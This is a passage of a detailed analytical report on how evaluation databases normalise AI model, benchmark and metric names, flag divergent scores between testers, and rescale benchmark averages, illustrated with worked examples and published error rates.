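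Keeping them apart can also rule out valid comparisons. Another organisation might also let GPT-4o reason on MMLU-Pro but call its metric "accuracy". Under the definitions in EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*, the software compares scores only if the model, the benchmark path and the metric are all the same. It would not check these two results against each other, although they might be comparable. Reuel and colleagues evidently prefer missing some valid comparisons to making misleading ones, which seems the better choice when the label is the only evidence of how the test was run.

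Two less prominent fields in the processed row look wrong. The benchmark's parent has the identifier "helm_capabilities" but the name "MMLU-Pro". The dataset name has also changed from "MMLU-Pro" in the original record to "helm_capabilities". Neither affects the match, because the main benchmark identifier is correct.

### One model or several snapshots?

OpenAI has released several dated versions, or snapshots, of GPT-4o under the same name. The software maps the November 2024 snapshot to "openai/gpt-4o" and puts the date in the variant field. Readers can then find this snapshot's score among all GPT-4o scores on MMLU-Pro, or filter by date for a particular snapshot.

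The information is kept, but it is no longer part of the model's identifier. A chart that groups results by identifier alone could combine several snapshots in one line, and a difference between snapshots would look like a disagreement between testers.

Results without a date are harder to handle. Every Eval Ever has 4,443 runs under the plain name "GPT-4o". If the software gives them the variant "default", as it does for Kimi-K2-Thinking, "default" will mean only that nobody recorded the snapshot, and two "default" results may come from different versions of the model.

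Storing the model and the date in separate fields is more flexible than treating each snapshot as a separate model, as long as whoever uses the data looks at both fields. Separate models would avoid false merges between dated results, but would leave undated results with no model to be assigned to and split a single product's scores across many pages.

### Five labels worked by hand

The next table shows the lookup results for five real labels. For this example, the alias table contains only "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", "GLM-5.2", "MMLU-Pro", "pass@3" and "HLE" (meaning the full set of questions), and the list of suffixes includes "FP8", a common type of quantisation. The project's real alias table is much larger, so its software may handle some of these labels differently.

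| Label | What the software compares | Step that decides | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | claude35sonnet | Normalised match | Claude-3.5-Sonnet | Yes |
| GLM-5.2-FP8 | glm52fp8, then glm52 | Suffix stripping | GLM-5.2 | Yes, for most purposes |
| MMLU-Pro leaderboard | mmluproleaderboard | No match | Kept for review | No, a missed match |
| pass^3 | pass3 | Normalised match | pass@3 | No, a false merge |
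| HLE, on Z.ai's card | HLE | Exact alias | Full HLE | No, a false merge |

"Claude 3.5 Sonnet" shows how much a space can matter. Batzner and colleagues count 604 runs under that name and 610 under "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", which puts them in eighth and seventh place among the repository's most-tested models. Together they have 1,214 runs, just ahead of the 1,211 for GPT-4 in second place. (Merging the different names of other models could change the order again.)

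For GLM-5.2-FP8, the software removes the suffix and files the result under GLM-5.2. This works well for an overview of GLM-5.2's scores. Someone studying whether compression makes a model worse needs to keep the two versions apart, and can still recover "FP8" from the original name, which the row preserves.

Every Eval Ever has 2,220 runs named "MMLU-Pro leaderboard". Adding "leaderboard" to the list of suffixes to remove would fix this name but not similar ones. For example, it would shorten the repository's "ARC Prize evaluations leaderboard" to "ARC Prize evaluations", which is not a benchmark name either. It is safer for a reviewer to add an alias that maps "MMLU-Pro leaderboard" to MMLU-Pro. Someone has apparently done so, because the project's page for MMLU-Pro lists that leaderboard among its sources.

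The error with "pass^3" is more serious, because that metric requires all three attempts to succeed and pass@3 requires only one. The labels differ only in a punctuation mark, which the normalised match removes. Adding "pass^3" to the alias table would prevent the mistake, because the software checks for exact aliases before it deletes punctuation.

Adding another alias cannot resolve the ambiguity of "HLE", which Z.ai uses for the text-only questions and Qwen apparently uses for the full set. The lookup that Reuel and colleagues describe uses the label and its type, but not the publisher, so "HLE" gets the same identifier on both cards. This mistake occurs in the software's most reliable step. To avoid it, someone would have to add a rule for Z.ai's card alone, based on the footnote that explains the label, and check the footnote again whenever Z.ai published a new card.

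## How often does the normaliser err, and what do its errors do?

Reuel and colleagues tested their matcher on 200 names each of models, metrics and benchmarks, drawn at random from Every Eval Ever, and marked each answer correct or incorrect by hand. The matcher was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks.

### What the percentages measure

None of the three figures is a whole number of names out of 200.

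| Type of name | Reported accuracy | Nearest possible values with 200 names | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 98.3% | 98.0% or 98.5% | about ±2 points |
| Metrics | 86.7% | 86.5% or 87.0% | about ±5 points |
| Benchmarks | 77.4% | 77.0% or 77.5% | about ±6 points |

The last column is based on an assumed sample of 200 names. For benchmarks, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.774 × 0.226 / 200) = 0.058, so the accuracy for all benchmark names in the repository is probably between 72% and 83%.

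The paper doesn't explain the odd percentages. Perhaps the team left some names out of the count. If so, it left out at least 19 of the 200 models, because no whole number of correct answers out of 182 to 200 rounds to 98.3%. (With 180 names and three errors, the figure fits.)

The names most likely to have been excluded are those for which the matcher found no match, but Reuel and colleagues don't explain how the test scored them. The meaning of the benchmark figure depends heavily on this. If "no match" counted as incorrect, many of the errors could be missed matches. If the team excluded those names, every error is a wrong identifier, and 22.6% of the matched names are under the wrong benchmark. Any missed matches would be additional errors.

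The test also gave each name the same weight, whether it had one result or thousands. Reviewers are more likely to notice mistakes in common names, so the share of results with the right benchmark may be higher than 77.4%. But Batzner and colleagues report that the 25 most common benchmarks account for barely a quarter of the results in the repository, so rare names matter too.

Finally, the team had refined its rules on the full dataset, which included the names in the test, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. A new source with its own naming habits would probably cause more errors.

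### How many results have all three names right?

A result is in the right place only if its model, benchmark and metric are all correct. If the three kinds of error were independent, the share of such results would be:

0.983 × 0.774 × 0.867 ≈ 0.66

About a third of results would then have at least one wrong name.

The errors are probably not independent, however. HELM's records put the metric and the benchmark in one phrase, such as "COT correct on MMLU-Pro", so failing to split it correctly can make both names wrong. A source that describes its benchmark vaguely is also likely to describe its metric vaguely. When errors fall on the same results, a larger share of results have all three names correct than if the errors were independent.

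Even if errors are not independent, the share of fully correct results would lie in a fairly narrow range, from 62.4% to 77.4%. It would be 77.4% if every model and metric error fell on a result that already had the wrong benchmark, and 62.4% (100 − 1.7 − 13.3 − 22.6) if no two errors fell on the same result. Sampling error adds a similar amount of uncertainty, since the estimate of 66% falls to 61% if benchmark accuracy is 72% and rises to 71% if it is 83%. All these figures assume that accuracy is the same for results as for names.

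A wrong identifier doesn't always spoil a comparison, because results mislabelled in the same way are still grouped together. If the normaliser filed every "GPQA Diamond" score under the full GPQA set, those scores would have the wrong heading but would still be comparable with one another. The comparison would become misleading if someone added a score from all 448 questions in the full set.

### Lost comparisons and false ones

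"Toolathlon" and "Tool Decathlon" are the same test. If the normaliser fails to match the names, Kimi K2.6's score goes in one column and Qwen3.5-397B's in another. Both scores are still correct, but readers may not realise they can compare them. The harm is greater in an average over all benchmarks, which would count this test twice for Kimi K2.5, because that model has a score of 27.8 under each name.

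A false merge produces a column that looks complete but mixes different tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, Z.ai's text-only score for GLM-5.2 is 40.5, and Moonshot AI's full-set score for Kimi K2.6 is 34.7. GLM-5.2 leads by 5.8 points in a merged column, but by only 4.1 points when compared with Kimi K2.6's text-only score of 36.4. The merge doesn't change the order here, but it accounts for almost a third of the apparent lead.

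The project software's 5% flag for conflicting scores can catch some false merges by accident. Kimi K2.6's two scores are only 1.7 points apart, so merging them would not trigger the flag. Qwen3.5-397B's scores on HLE and HLE-Verified, 28.7 and 37.6, would trigger it, but readers would see what look like conflicting scores on one test and could easily blame the evaluation settings. The flag cannot catch a false merge if no model has scores on both tests.

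Both kinds of error also distort the project's own statistics. Reuel and colleagues warn that splitting one benchmark into two understates how many benchmarks have results from several sources, and that merging different benchmarks exaggerates how often scores conflict.

Missed matches are also easier to repair than false merges, because unmatched names go to a reviewer, while a false merge is found only if someone suspects a problem.

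### What looser rules gain and lose

Looser rules find more true matches and create more false ones. A common way to loosen a rule is to allow a small edit distance, which is the number of characters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. The table gives the edit distance for seven pairs of names, ignoring capitalisation, spaces and punctuation.

| Pair | Same test? | Edit distance |
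|---|---|---|
| MCPMark, MCP-Mark | Yes | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminal Bench 2 | Yes | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No | 1 |
| AIME 25, AIME 26 | No | 1 |
| Toolathlon, Tool Decathlon | Yes | 3 |
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro | No | 3 |
| HMMT 2026 (Feb), HMMT Feb. 2026 | Yes | 6 |

With a limit of 0, the software finds one of the four true matches and makes no false merges. A limit of 1 adds one true match and two false merges. A limit of 3 finds the Tool Decathlon match but merges MMLU with MMLU-Pro, and would also merge MMLU with MATH, an unrelated test. Matching the two HMMT labels would require a limit of 6, which would merge any two names of six characters or fewer, such as GPQA and HLE. Scaling the limit to name length would keep GPQA and HLE apart, but it could not separate the two versions of Terminal-Bench without losing the match between "2.0" and "2".

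The number of possible mistakes grows quickly with the number of benchmarks. The project's 635 benchmarks form 635 × 634 / 2 = 201,295 pairs that should stay apart. A rule that wrongly merged one pair in a thousand would make about 200 such errors.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately accept one loose rule, which files quantised copies of a model under the original's name. For example, an original model might score 80 on a test and a heavily compressed copy 74. The shared name lets someone looking up the model find the copy's result, which they would otherwise miss. But the six-point gap triggers the flag for conflicting scores, even if both tests were done properly. If one organisation had tested both versions, the software could average their scores to 77, which neither version scored, before comparing that organisation with others.

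The accuracy figure for models depends partly on what counts as the same model. The team presumably marked merged copies as correct, since its rules merge them on purpose. A researcher studying quantisation would count those merges as errors and get a figure below 98.3%.

### Learned matching, from 2019 onwards

No spelling rule can match "Name Tagging" with "Named Entity Recognition", two names for the task of finding people, places and organisations in a text. Researchers trying to build leaderboards from scientific papers ran into this problem well before model cards became common. Their studies usually report F1, which here combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that the system finds). False merges lower precision, and missed matches lower recall.

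*Identification of Tasks, Datasets, Evaluation Metrics, and Numeric Scores* (Hou, Jochim and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early system called TDMS-IE. The team first cleaned up an existing collection of leaderboards by hand, for example by changing "F-score" and "Fscore" to "F1". This gave them 77 combinations of task, dataset and metric, each with at least five papers. They then trained a language model to judge from selected parts of a paper whether each combination applied. They wanted the model to learn, for example, to link "Rg-2" in a table to the metric ROUGE-2.

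On papers with at least one of the 77 combinations, TDMS-IE reached an F1 of 66.0, against 10.6 for a program that searched for the exact names. That program had no table of aliases, so the gap overstates the advantage over a normaliser like the one in Evaluation Cards. In a separate test on combinations absent from its training data, TDMS-IE's F1 was 54.9.

Many of the system's errors were false merges. When Hou and colleagues ran it on 3,850 other papers, most of the wrong answers they checked had the right task but the wrong dataset. For a 2014 test of English-to-French translation, only one of the system's top ten papers was a correct match. Most of the others reported results on related tests, such as the 2012 version or the English-to-German one.

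Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2023), in *ORKG-Leaderboards*, took a similar approach with 1,548 combinations and more than 4,000 papers, and reached an F1 of about 93. They made negative examples by pairing papers with combinations chosen at random from other papers. A random combination is usually easy to reject, so the score may not hold for names that differ only in a year or a language.

### Language models with and without a list

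Both of these systems choose from a fixed list, which is a problem because new benchmarks appear constantly. Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Performance Tracking*, tested what happens when the list is incomplete. They annotated 43 papers on language processing by hand to create the SciLead dataset. A language model extracted the names of tasks, datasets and metrics from each paper, then used a second prompt to try to match each name to an entry on the list. When part of the list was missing, the software added any name the model couldn't match as a new entry.

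The team also tried a simpler matching method, which converted each name into a list of numbers (an embedding) and chose the entry with the most similar embedding. Both methods started from the same extracted names, so any difference in their scores comes from the matching step. For dataset names, matching with a language model instead of embeddings raised F1 from 83.0 to 89.2 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and from 80.5 to 89.9 with Meta's Llama 3. With the older Llama 2, it lowered F1 from 63.5 to 58.6.

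*MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) tested newer models on the same 43 papers, with a harder task. The models had to extract all 3,568 results instead of only the best ones, and separate training data from test data. The table gives the F1 for dataset and metric names in both studies. In the "incomplete" columns, Şahinuç and colleagues removed part of the list, while *MetaLead* gave the models no list.

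| Study | Model | Datasets, full list | Datasets, incomplete | Metrics, full list | Metrics, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Şahinuç and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 89.2 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 90.7 |
| Şahinuç and colleagues | Llama 3 | 89.9 | 64.8 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| Timmer and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 74.0 | 53.9 | 83.9 | 78.7 |
| Timmer and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.6 | 64.6 | 81.3 | 63.8 |

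Without the full list, every model scored 8 to 25 points lower on dataset names. Metric names were less affected, except with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores in the newer study are lower because its task is harder, so they do not show that the newer models are worse at matching names.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 77.4% for benchmarks in Evaluation Cards, because they include mistakes in reading the papers and because SciLead has only 71 datasets to choose from. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

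When part of the list was missing, a model in the 2024 study matched the English part of CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles, to the German part. Such mistakes were less common when the list started out empty, perhaps because it held fewer similar but wrong entries. In the 2026 study, the same test data appeared as "CoNLL-2003 English" in some models' output and "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" in others'. The software would miss this match unless it removed "(test)".

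How the software puts the question to the model also matters. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) reports that, in an earlier study of matching database records, comparing candidates with each other raised F1 by 10.7 points over judging each pair separately. Showing the model all the candidates at once added another 5.3 points.

Evidence from another field suggests that language models can reduce false merges. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests methods for deciding whether two records describe the same person or company. The existing matcher, a statistical formula based on 18 features such as similar names and dates, found 99.4% of the true matches, but 15.5% of the matches it reported were false. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reduced the share of false matches to 10.2% and still found 98.7% of the true ones. But those records contain dates and other details that a benchmark label lacks.

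The closest test of learned methods on model cards is a search experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which the best method's top result was a related table 66.5% of the time. Tables counted as related if their models were connected through papers, model cards or training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can recognise two names for one benchmark.

### Why keep the rules?

Unlike rules, language models may give different answers to the same input. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* cites an earlier study in which no model tested, including GPT-4, gave fully consistent answers across two identical runs. The choice of prompt affected consistency more than the temperature did. Without a starting list, the order of the papers can also matter, because each new name becomes an entry that later names can match. A public table that changed with the order of its sources would be hard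 to cite. Şahinuç and colleagues therefore ran the test without a starting list in three random orders and averaged the scores.

The rules in Evaluation Cards can change too, whenever someone adds an alias. But according to its guide for researchers, snapshots will be dated and never edited retroactively, and each correction will get a new version. Someone who cites a snapshot's date can therefore repeat an analysis on the same data.

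Rules are also easier to inspect and correct than prompts. Before changing an alias, a reviewer can list every row the change will affect. Changing a prompt to fix one match could alter others, and the only way to find out is to run the whole collection again.

The two methods could be combined, with a language model suggesting an alias for each unmatched name and a reviewer accepting or rejecting it. Accepted aliases would go into the table as ordinary rules, so there would be fewer missed matches and the results would be just as repeatable. Kabongo and colleagues do something similar, with people curating the leaderboards with help from the software. This would not fix Z.ai's "HLE", because that label already matches an alias exactly and so would not go to the reviewer.

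## Once the names match, how many scores can be compared?

Readers can trust a comparison of two scores with matching names if they know the evaluation settings were similar, or if someone else has run the same tests and got similar results. Reuel and colleagues counted how often the results in their collection meet either condition. On 4 June 2026, the collection contained 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results come from harness logs, leaderboards and direct contributions, so they favour English-language benchmarks and leading models.

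### Missing settings

The collection has 50,461 different combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For each one, the software checks whether the record includes the temperature and the output limit. For agentic benchmarks, it also checks for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these fields is missing for 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%, which leaves 1,763 with none missing.

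The output limit is missing for 95.6% of combinations and the temperature for 93.9%. Since 96.5% lack at least one required setting, at least 93.0% must lack both of these. No agentic combination includes the plan or the limits. Records for well-known models and benchmarks are hardly more complete. At least one required setting is missing from 202 of GPT-5's 213 results and from 4,975 of the 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro.

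In some ways this check is too easy to pass, because a record with a temperature and an output limit can still leave out the prompt, the number of worked examples and the version of the harness. The check also fails some results for missing settings that don't apply to them. A harness that compares the probabilities of the answer options doesn't generate any text, so it has no temperature or output limit to report.

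The EvalEval Coalition has since replaced the check with one that covers eight items and applies each only where it is relevant:

| Item | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Decoding (temperature or a similar setting) | runs not scored from probabilities |
| Output length | runs not scored from probabilities |
| Reasoning budget | runs with reasoning |
| Harness | all runs |
| Harness version | all runs |
| Test set | all runs |
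| Context handling | agentic runs |
| Number of attempts | agentic runs |

Under the new check, 78% of the 134,652 combinations now on the EvalEval Coalition's home page lack at least one item. The most common gaps are output length (77%) and decoding (76%). The drop from 96.5% to 78% doesn't show that reporting has improved, because both the check and the collection have changed.

The new check may also miss some gaps. According to the published formula, an item counts as disclosed if any of its fields has an entry. But under the repository's format, contributors should enter "unknown" if they don't know the harness version, as in HELM's record for GPT-4o. Unless the software makes an exception for that word, it will count the version as disclosed.

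### Do developers report less than third parties?

Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and a third party. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the third parties' records. They conclude that developers' own reporting is weaker than third parties'.

That may be true, but the figures describe only the records in the collection, not everything developers publish. A developer might give the temperature in a footnote or a technical report, and whoever copied the score into a database might leave it out. A third party that submits its harness logs has an advantage, because a converter can copy the settings automatically. Finding out how much developers leave out would require checking the original documents for those 180 pairs.

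Every Eval Ever, the repository that supplies the results, has similar gaps. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often certain fields are filled in for each of 31 harnesses and reporting formats in the repository, then averaged the rates, giving each equal weight.

| Field | Average share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Web address or dataset of the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
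| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Output limit | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

The fields that name normalisation needs are mostly there, while those that would help explain a difference between two scores are mostly empty.

The figure for the inference platform is 27% when every format counts equally, but nearly 99% of individual runs leave the platform blank or give it as "unknown". A few large sources dominate the second figure. The largest, a website for research papers called alphaXiv, supplies 71% of all runs. Some of the blanks are also legitimate because, under the instructions, this field is only for models accessed through a remote service, and models run locally have a different one.

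In their audit, Reuel and colleagues list 28 fields that should describe each benchmark and its results, and report that the median benchmark has three of them (10.7%). Most of the benchmarks have no description from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the median benchmark is one of those. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description score 93% for documentation and the rest score 11%. The 10.7% therefore mainly reflects how many benchmarks Auto-BenchmarkCards covers, and is weak evidence of how well their creators documented them.

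### How the comparability flag works

When a collection has several scores for the same model, benchmark and metric, software can check whether they agree even if the settings are missing. Reuel and colleagues' software calculates:

divergence = (highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The software flags scores as divergent if the formula's result is above 0.05, which for a percentage means a gap of more than five points. It compares scores from different setups used by the same party, and it also compares parties after averaging each party's scores across its setups. The formula needs a highest possible score, so it doesn't work for metrics such as perplexity, which have no upper limit.

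The project's page for MMLU-Pro includes these scores for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team:

| Source | Score |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 76.40 |
| MMLU-Pro leaderboard | 70.41 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 11.96 |

The divergence is (76.40 − 11.96) / 100 = 0.644, almost 13 times the threshold. Without the lowest score it would be 0.060, still just enough for a flag. So the flag looks the same whether the sources differ by six points or by 64.

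The lowest score probably says little about the model's knowledge. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would earn about 10%. A more likely cause is the way the leaderboard ran the test. Masters and colleagues list two other large gaps between developers' own MMLU-Pro scores and those on the same leaderboard, of about 18.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 22 for Qwen2.5-72B. Meta's score for the Llama model came from a run with chain of thought. (The leaderboard also displays rescaled scores, which could explain part of these two gaps.)

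The summary page shows a single number, which is the median of all the reported results, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*. For QwQ-32B, the median of the three scores is 70.41, which is a sensible choice because the outlier does not distort it. The median is less useful when there are only two scores, because it is then their midpoint. Reuel and colleagues give the example of "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, with 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, another organisation that tests models. The midpoint is 41.35%, a score that neither organisation reported.

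### Why the paper gives both 7.2% and 51.9%

Reuel and colleagues report that scores from different parties diverge in 7.2% of cases by one count and 51.9% by another. The two percentages have different denominators:

| What the paper counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs of model and benchmark | 49,865 |
| Pairs with results from more than one party | about 900 (1.8% of all pairs) |
| Pairs with at least one flagged metric | about 65 (7.2% of the 900) |
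| Metric groups with scores from several organisations | 181 |
| Flagged metric groups | 94 (51.9% of the 181) |

A metric group is all the scores for one model on one benchmark with one metric. Each group belongs to a single model-benchmark pair, so the 181 groups cover at most 181 pairs. In at least roughly 700 other pairs, several parties published results but no two organisations had a score on the same metric. Some of these organisations may have used the same metric under different names, such as "accuracy" and HELM's "COT correct".

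The 7.2% figure is calculated as if the scores in all those untested pairs agreed. The paper introduces the second figure with the word "equivalently", but the two figures measure different things. The 51.9% figure measures how often organisations disagree when the software can compare their scores.

Even that figure may not apply to benchmarks in general. The whole audit contains 181 comparisons, and the panel on the MMLU-Pro page alone shows 172 models compared, 82 of which diverge. Either MMLU-Pro accounts for most of the audit's comparisons, or the panel uses a different counting method.

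The home page now lists divergence between parties as 21%. It doesn't state the denominator, so readers can't tell whether disagreement has become more or less common. For different setups used by the same party, it gives both counts: 475 of 2,761 groups diverge, or about 17%.

### What the flag gets wrong

The threshold is the same for every benchmark and is not adjusted for chance, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most for small tests. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of the 30 problems in one year's AIME contest, and two testers each run it once with identical settings. Their scores will differ by two or more problems (at least 6.7 points) about 63% of the time, and the software would flag every such difference. False alarms should be less common in practice, because real models solve some problems every time and others never, and many testers average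 several runs.

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. With the same 80% chance on each, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of only half a point. A gap of three points would almost certainly have a real cause, but it wouldn't trigger the flag. The threshold is also too loose near the top of the scale. A model that scores 95% makes five times as many mistakes as one that scores 99%, yet the software treats the two scores as agreeing.

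A better rule would compare the gap with the benchmark's margin of error. But calculating that margin requires at least the number of questions or runs, which the repository's records usually lack.

Another problem is that the published formula treats each type of evaluator, such as first-party or third-party, as a single party, so it does not measure disagreement between organisations of the same type. If a developer reports 70% and two third parties report 60% and 80%, the formula averages the third-party scores to 70% and gives a divergence of zero, even though those two scores are 20 points apart. QwQ-32B's three scores all appear to come from third parties, so the formula, applied literally, would have only one party and nothing to compare.

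The software evidently doesn't always follow the formula, because the MMLU-Pro panel compares individual sources rather than types of evaluator. This might explain why the paper mentions only six divergent models on MMLU-Pro while the panel shows 82. Only 12 models on that benchmark have both first-party and third-party results, so a count by type of evaluator could not be much higher than six. However, the paper's example is Llama 3.2, for which both scores seem to come from third parties. The EvalEval Coalition's current guide still defines parties by type, so anyone who wants to reuse the flag should check the code first.

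Some flags may also result from incorrect name matches, since the software matches only 77.4% of benchmarks correctly. The Llama 3.2 example could be a similar error, but in the model's name rather than the benchmark's. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters, and the paper doesn't say which of them each organisation tested. A gap of 40.9 points would be unsurprising if one tested a small model and the other a large one.

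GPT-5's results on MATH-500 raise a similar doubt. They range from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis, or from about 76 wrong answers to about six, which is too large a gap to be chance. The testers may have used different levels of reasoning effort, but the lower score could also come from the full MATH test set, since "MATH" can refer to either. The flag is correct because the two numbers shouldn't be treated as the same measurement, but the cause could be the model, the settings or the matching.

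Matching scores can also mislead. If an aggregator such as LLM Stats copies a developer's figure, the software may record identical scores from two organisations even though nobody has repeated the test. The match is therefore not evidence that a repeat test would give the same score.

### Results that nobody else has checked

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a result, so the software cannot flag divergence between parties. It can still flag different setups if that party reports more than one. For most results, though, the absence of a flag means only that no comparison was possible.

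The share of results that come only from the developer is 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The agentic figure is the most worrying, because the scaffold alone can change some models' scores by more than ten points. A result from only one third party hasn't been checked either. An independent tester has less reason to favour the model, but can still use an unsuitable prompt or run into errors from a provider.

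### Do published scores hold up when someone reruns the test?

Users who try to reproduce a published score sometimes fail. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) examined discussions on Hugging Face. Among those in which users compared models, 12 were about benchmarks, and in about half of these, users had trouble reproducing the published scores. Some had used the officially recommended software and settings and still got noticeably different results. The study can't establish how often this happens, because 12 discussions are very few and people whose results match the model card have little reason to start one.

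*Model Hubs and Beyond* seems to provide a much stronger result. It reports that about 88% of authors overstated their models' performance in the model card. The models were sentiment analysis classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers selected the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 such models on Hugging Face and tested them on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. They then compared the results with the scores in the model cards, using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

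The 88% covers only the models whose scores could be compared. About 60% of the 500 model cards had no score. The researchers excluded another 10% because the cards didn't report macro F1, and about 4% because of errors during testing. If these groups don't overlap, about 130 models remain, and roughly 114 of them did worse in the new tests than in their model cards.

More importantly, the researchers didn't repeat the model authors' tests. Hardly any of the cards named the data behind the score, so the researchers used their three datasets instead. A classifier built for one kind of text usually does worse on another, even if its author reported the original score honestly. The paper describes one of the 500, "german-sentiment-bert", as a popular model that generalises poorly, based partly on its rank of 266th on the easier tweets. Those tweets are in English, so a German model's low rank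 is unsurprising and doesn't suggest that its card is wrong.

The researchers also tested the models on each complete dataset, including the part meant for training, which should have raised the scores of any model trained on that data. About 55 of the 500 cards named one of the three datasets as training data. Other scores may have been too low, because 23% of the models had unclear output labels, such as "LABEL_0", with no explanation of which sentiment each one meant. If the researchers had to guess and got it wrong, even a good model would have scored badly.

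The team also collected 1,000 comments from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries. The models' F1 averaged 0.41 on these comments, compared with 0.74 in the model cards. But the four students who labelled the comments often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When people can't agree on the right answers, no model can score close to 1, so part of the drop comes from the test itself.

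The study gives good evidence that a sentiment model's published score is a poor guide to how the model will perform on other texts. Its evidence that authors exaggerate is weak, because a fair test would need the original data and settings. The study covers only one task and mostly small models, and the researchers warn against generalising to other tasks.

Reruns of language models on standard benchmarks, where everyone can use the same questions, have come much closer to the published figures. In Mai and Liang's rerun of MMLU, for example, the largest gap was five points.

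## Does rescaling scores make models comparable?

Rescaling puts scores from different tests on a common scale, usually so that someone can average them. On the Hugging Face hub it became familiar through the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in June 2024. The first version had used raw scores, as a maintainer confirmed in reply to Abulaphia's *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*, a question on the hub. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that launched the second version, explains the change. Models had caught up with people on several of the old benchmarks, and some had possibly trained on test questions. Hugging Face switched to six harder benchmarks and applied one formula to every score before averaging:

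rescaled score = 100 × (score − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The baseline is the score expected from guessing. On tests with open answers it is 0, so their scores stay the same.

Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models, and burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" in a March 2025 post on the hub. Its formula is still common. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a ranking for Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, uses it, as does *PoETa v2* (2025), a collection of tests in Portuguese. *PoETa v2* justifies the formula with a simple example. A model that only guesses would have an average raw score of 12.5% across one four-option test and one open-answer test, and rescaling lowers this to 0.

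### How rescaling can change a ranking

Rescaling can't change the order of the models on a single test with a single baseline, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. It does widen the gaps between scores. Hugging Face notes in its launch post that Llama-3-70B-Instruct scores 15 points below its pretrained version on GPQA (4.92 against 19.67). Reversing the formula gives raw scores of 28.7 and 39.8, which are 11 points apart.

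The order of averages can change, however. Suppose test X has four options and test Y has open answers:

| Model | X, raw | Y, raw | Raw mean | X, rescaled | Y, rescaled | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 40 | 50.0 |
| B | 60 | 51 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 51 | 48.8 |

B leads on the raw mean and A on the rescaled one. The division causes this reversal, since subtracting the baseline lowers both models' averages equally. Each raw point on X becomes 100/75, or 1.33, rescaled points, so A's lead of 10 on that test grows to 13.3, while B's lead of 11 on Y stays the same. On a two-option test, each raw point would become two rescaled points.

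Rescaling therefore changes each benchmark's weight in the average, as Hugging Face acknowledges. The raw mean also has weights, since it counts a point on X the same as a point on Y even though X has only 75 points between guessing and a perfect score. Rescaling is better if the full range from guessing to a perfect score should count equally on every test, but a lead that appears under only one of the two weightings is poor evidence that a model is better.

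*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the guessing baseline and the perfect score with two reference scores for each test. The lower one becomes 0 and the upper one 1, and results outside that range are not clipped. The team took the upper reference from stronger models as development went on, and the report warns that averages are directly comparable only if they use the same references. If the example above keeps the baselines of 25 and 0 as lower references but takes its upper references from a model that scores 95 on X and 60 on Y, A averages 0.655 and B 0.675, so the change of references puts B ahead again.

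### Scores below the baseline

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the leaderboard's guide to the method, sets any score below the baseline to 0. This rule alone can reverse a ranking, and it does so in the launch post's own example, which has one open-answer test and one two-option test:

| Model | Open answers | Two options | Raw mean | Rescaled mean | Rescaled mean, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
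| A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 25 | −5 | 5 |

The rescaling formula alone widens A's lead from one point to seven. B leads only because its score of −20 on the two-option test is then changed to 0, although the post attributes B's lead to rescaling.

Setting below-chance scores to zero is defensible, since 40% on a two-option test is more likely to be bad luck than negative knowledge. But it raises the average score of models that guess, because it removes only the bad luck. With 100 two-option questions, a guesser's rescaled score has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the rule raises its average from 0 to about 4. This hardly matters for strong models, but it mattered on this leaderboard because many models scored close to chance on GPQA and MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles.

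### Which baseline?

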